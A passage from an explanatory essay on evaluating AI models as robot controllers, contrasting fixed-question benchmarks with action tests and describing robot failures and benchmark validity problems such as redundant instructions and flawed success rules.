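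But the models were bad at loading machines. In 90 attempts they got five dishes into the dishwasher, and the washing machine was empty at the end of every laundry episode. All of them would presumably answer correctly if asked where dirty plates and laundry go. MFE-ETP would class that as operation knowledge, an aspect on which models already did well in 2024, so a lack of it evidently did not cause these failures.

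### How few models have taken both kinds of test

Yang and colleagues ranked 44 robot controllers on a single scale, using results from four simulated benchmarks. Some controllers had been tested on more than one benchmark, which let the team compare others that had no benchmark in common. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, ranked 39th. GPT-6 Astra, released five months later and using the same control software, ranked sixth.

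GPT-5.5 answered most of the questions in Embodied-BenchForge correctly, even though it ranked near the bottom at controlling a robot arm. It also completed most of that benchmark's interactive tasks, so what counts as "acting" varies considerably from test to test.

That is a single model, so there is no ranking to compare. MFE-ETP adds GPT-4V and MiniCPM, which tied on questions and differed greatly on plans, but they wrote their plans without carrying them out. Three models spread over different tests are not enough to calculate a correlation.

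Artificial Analysis tested nine models, judging by its 90 dishwasher episodes. Giving all nine the 400 ERQA questions under the same conditions would allow a better comparison, and would take little work compared with running a simulated humanoid. The result would be rough, because with nine models only a correlation above about 0.67 would be statistically significant.

Yang and colleagues also found that the general models have different strengths from trained robot controllers. Three of the general models scored 12 points higher on RoboDojo's open-ended tasks than expected from their overall level, and 4 points higher on its memory tasks, but 7 points lower on precise tasks and 9 points lower on long ones. This fits the idea that question-answering ability helps a robot work out what to do more than it helps the robot move, though three models on one benchmark are weak evidence.

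The weakness in precision may not last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published by a robotics company, combines many action benchmarks in an index and reports no measurable progress on precise tasks in the year to August 2026. Over the next three months, the leading system's odds of success rose 21-fold, enough to raise a success rate from 5 per cent to about 52 per cent. General models now hold the top two places in the index.

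### What a fixed question can't test

A fixed question supplies the images needed to answer it, but a robot often has to find a better view. In one of GPT-6 Astra's physical tasks, a robot had to put a flower in a vase. A one-armed robot held the stem from above, where its wrist camera couldn't see the mouth of the vase, and dropped the flower beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, the model moved the free arm until its camera showed the mouth, then put the flower in. The model had no demonstration to copy. People who operate robots remotely usually watch the scene directly, so their recordings rarely show a robot moving a camera to see around an obstacle.

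The model also has to check whether its actions worked. In a simulated task, GPT-6 Astra had to hang mugs on pegs. A mug's handle overlapped a peg in the head camera's image, and the model took this as proof that the mug was hanging there, but the mug ended up on the table. A benchmark could turn this into a question by showing an image and asking whether the mug is on the peg. Google DeepMind advertises this kind of success detection as an ability of Gemini Robotics ER 2. But such a question specifies what to check and supplies the view, whereas during the task the model had to recognise without prompting that one view wasn't enough.

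When a check does reveal a failure, the robot has to recover from a situation it created. GPT-6 Astra can do this. After failing to fold a pair of glasses, it approached them from the side, lifted them slightly to test its grip and finished the task. But some mistakes can't be undone. In a pouring task, the cup tipped over early on, and although the model stood it up and continued pouring, the liquid had already spilled on the table. Questions about failures, such as those in RoboBench, test whether a model can identify what went wrong in an attempt it didn't make, but not whether it can find another way to do the task or would have avoided an irreversible mistake.

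In long tasks, the model must also avoid undoing its earlier work. In one episode, GPT-6 Astra put away a laptop and hung a pair of headphones on a stand, then went back to adjust an earcup and pulled the headphones off the stand. An evaluator who asked about the objects just before that adjustment would have recorded both as correctly stored.

Finally, a model can make the right decision too late. The team built a simulated flat in which the clock keeps running while the model thinks, and asked it to make breakfast. GPT-6 Astra watched an egg and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. But each decision took seconds, and the burner went off about 90 seconds late, by which time the egg had charred. The decision would have earned full marks as an answer to a question. The team presents this and four other failures in the flat as examples, not as measured rates, but slowness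 is a general problem. On the physical humanoid, the model spent about 90 per cent of each run thinking, and one manipulation trial took over an hour.

### Action tests have validity problems too

Action tests avoid these gaps, but a robot can also succeed without the ability a test is supposed to measure. *RoboFollow* (2026) points out that some scenes allow only one task, which makes the instruction redundant. A robot facing a table with one cup and one tray can do well without reading the instruction. In RoboSemanticBench, π0 almost always grasped a block but seldom the correct one, so it would have looked nearly perfect if the table had held only one block.

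Running the robot with no instruction, or with the wrong one, is the equivalent of a blind baseline here. If the robot completes the intended task as often as it does with the correct instruction, the test doesn't measure whether it follows instructions. Scenes with several possible tasks make the test even better, because the correct outcome from the same starting position can depend on the instruction.

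Test conditions can also matter more than the choice of model. GPT-6 Astra scored 15.6 per cent on RoboDojo without demonstrations and 81.9 per cent with demonstrations and ten times the steps. That range includes Claude Fable 5.2's 65 per cent and the 42 per cent that Yang and colleagues give for the best trained controller. A comparison between models therefore means little unless both had the same demonstrations and step limit.

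Both the demonstrations and the extra steps can be justified. Developers normally train specialised controllers on a benchmark's demonstrations, so withholding them from a general model would put it at a disadvantage. A strict step limit can also cut off a robot that is about to correct its mistake. But demonstrations help most when the test closely resembles them, and a new household task may come with none. The extra steps also involved none of the wear, danger or waiting that they would on a real robot. RoboDojo's standard limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, while the model computed for an average of 55 minutes with the simulated world paused.

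The way a model gives commands affects its score, much as answer format does in a question-answering test. Without demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra scored 18.1 per cent on RoboDojo when it gave a direction and a distance, and 9.7 per cent when it had to specify the angle of each joint. Results can also partly reflect the skill of people who write routines for the robot. One physical robot with dexterous hands failed all three attempts to grasp something, then succeeded three times out of three after a person wrote grasping routines for it.

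The rules for success can be wrong, just as an answer key can. In BEHAVIOR, a robot passes the bacon-cooking task as soon as all the bacon counts as cooked, even if the bacon is burnt or the stove is still on. A condiment task in another benchmark, Bench2Dex, is too strict. The robot has to put three condiments in a box, but it fails if the soy sauce and vinegar bottles aren't upright, a requirement that isn't in the instruction.

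Checking only the end of an episode misses other faults. In the simulated flat, GPT-6 Astra opened the refrigerator to put away some milk, then left to carry fruit, leaving the door open for nearly eight minutes. The door was closed by the end, so a final check would have missed this. The team proposes scoring the whole run instead, with deadlines for actions like closing the refrigerator, but the simulator would then have to model heat, liquids and contact accurately enough for the score to be meaningful.

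Action tests also saturate quickly. Yang and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best controller can be expected to succeed at least half the time on 90 per cent of its tasks. Of their four benchmarks, only RoboDojo isn't saturated yet, and they expect it to become saturated by about September 2027.

Success in simulation should predict success on a physical robot. The GPT-6 Astra team notes that researchers have shown this link for short tabletop tasks, but not for long household ones. The team's own results with rigid objects matched the simulations well.
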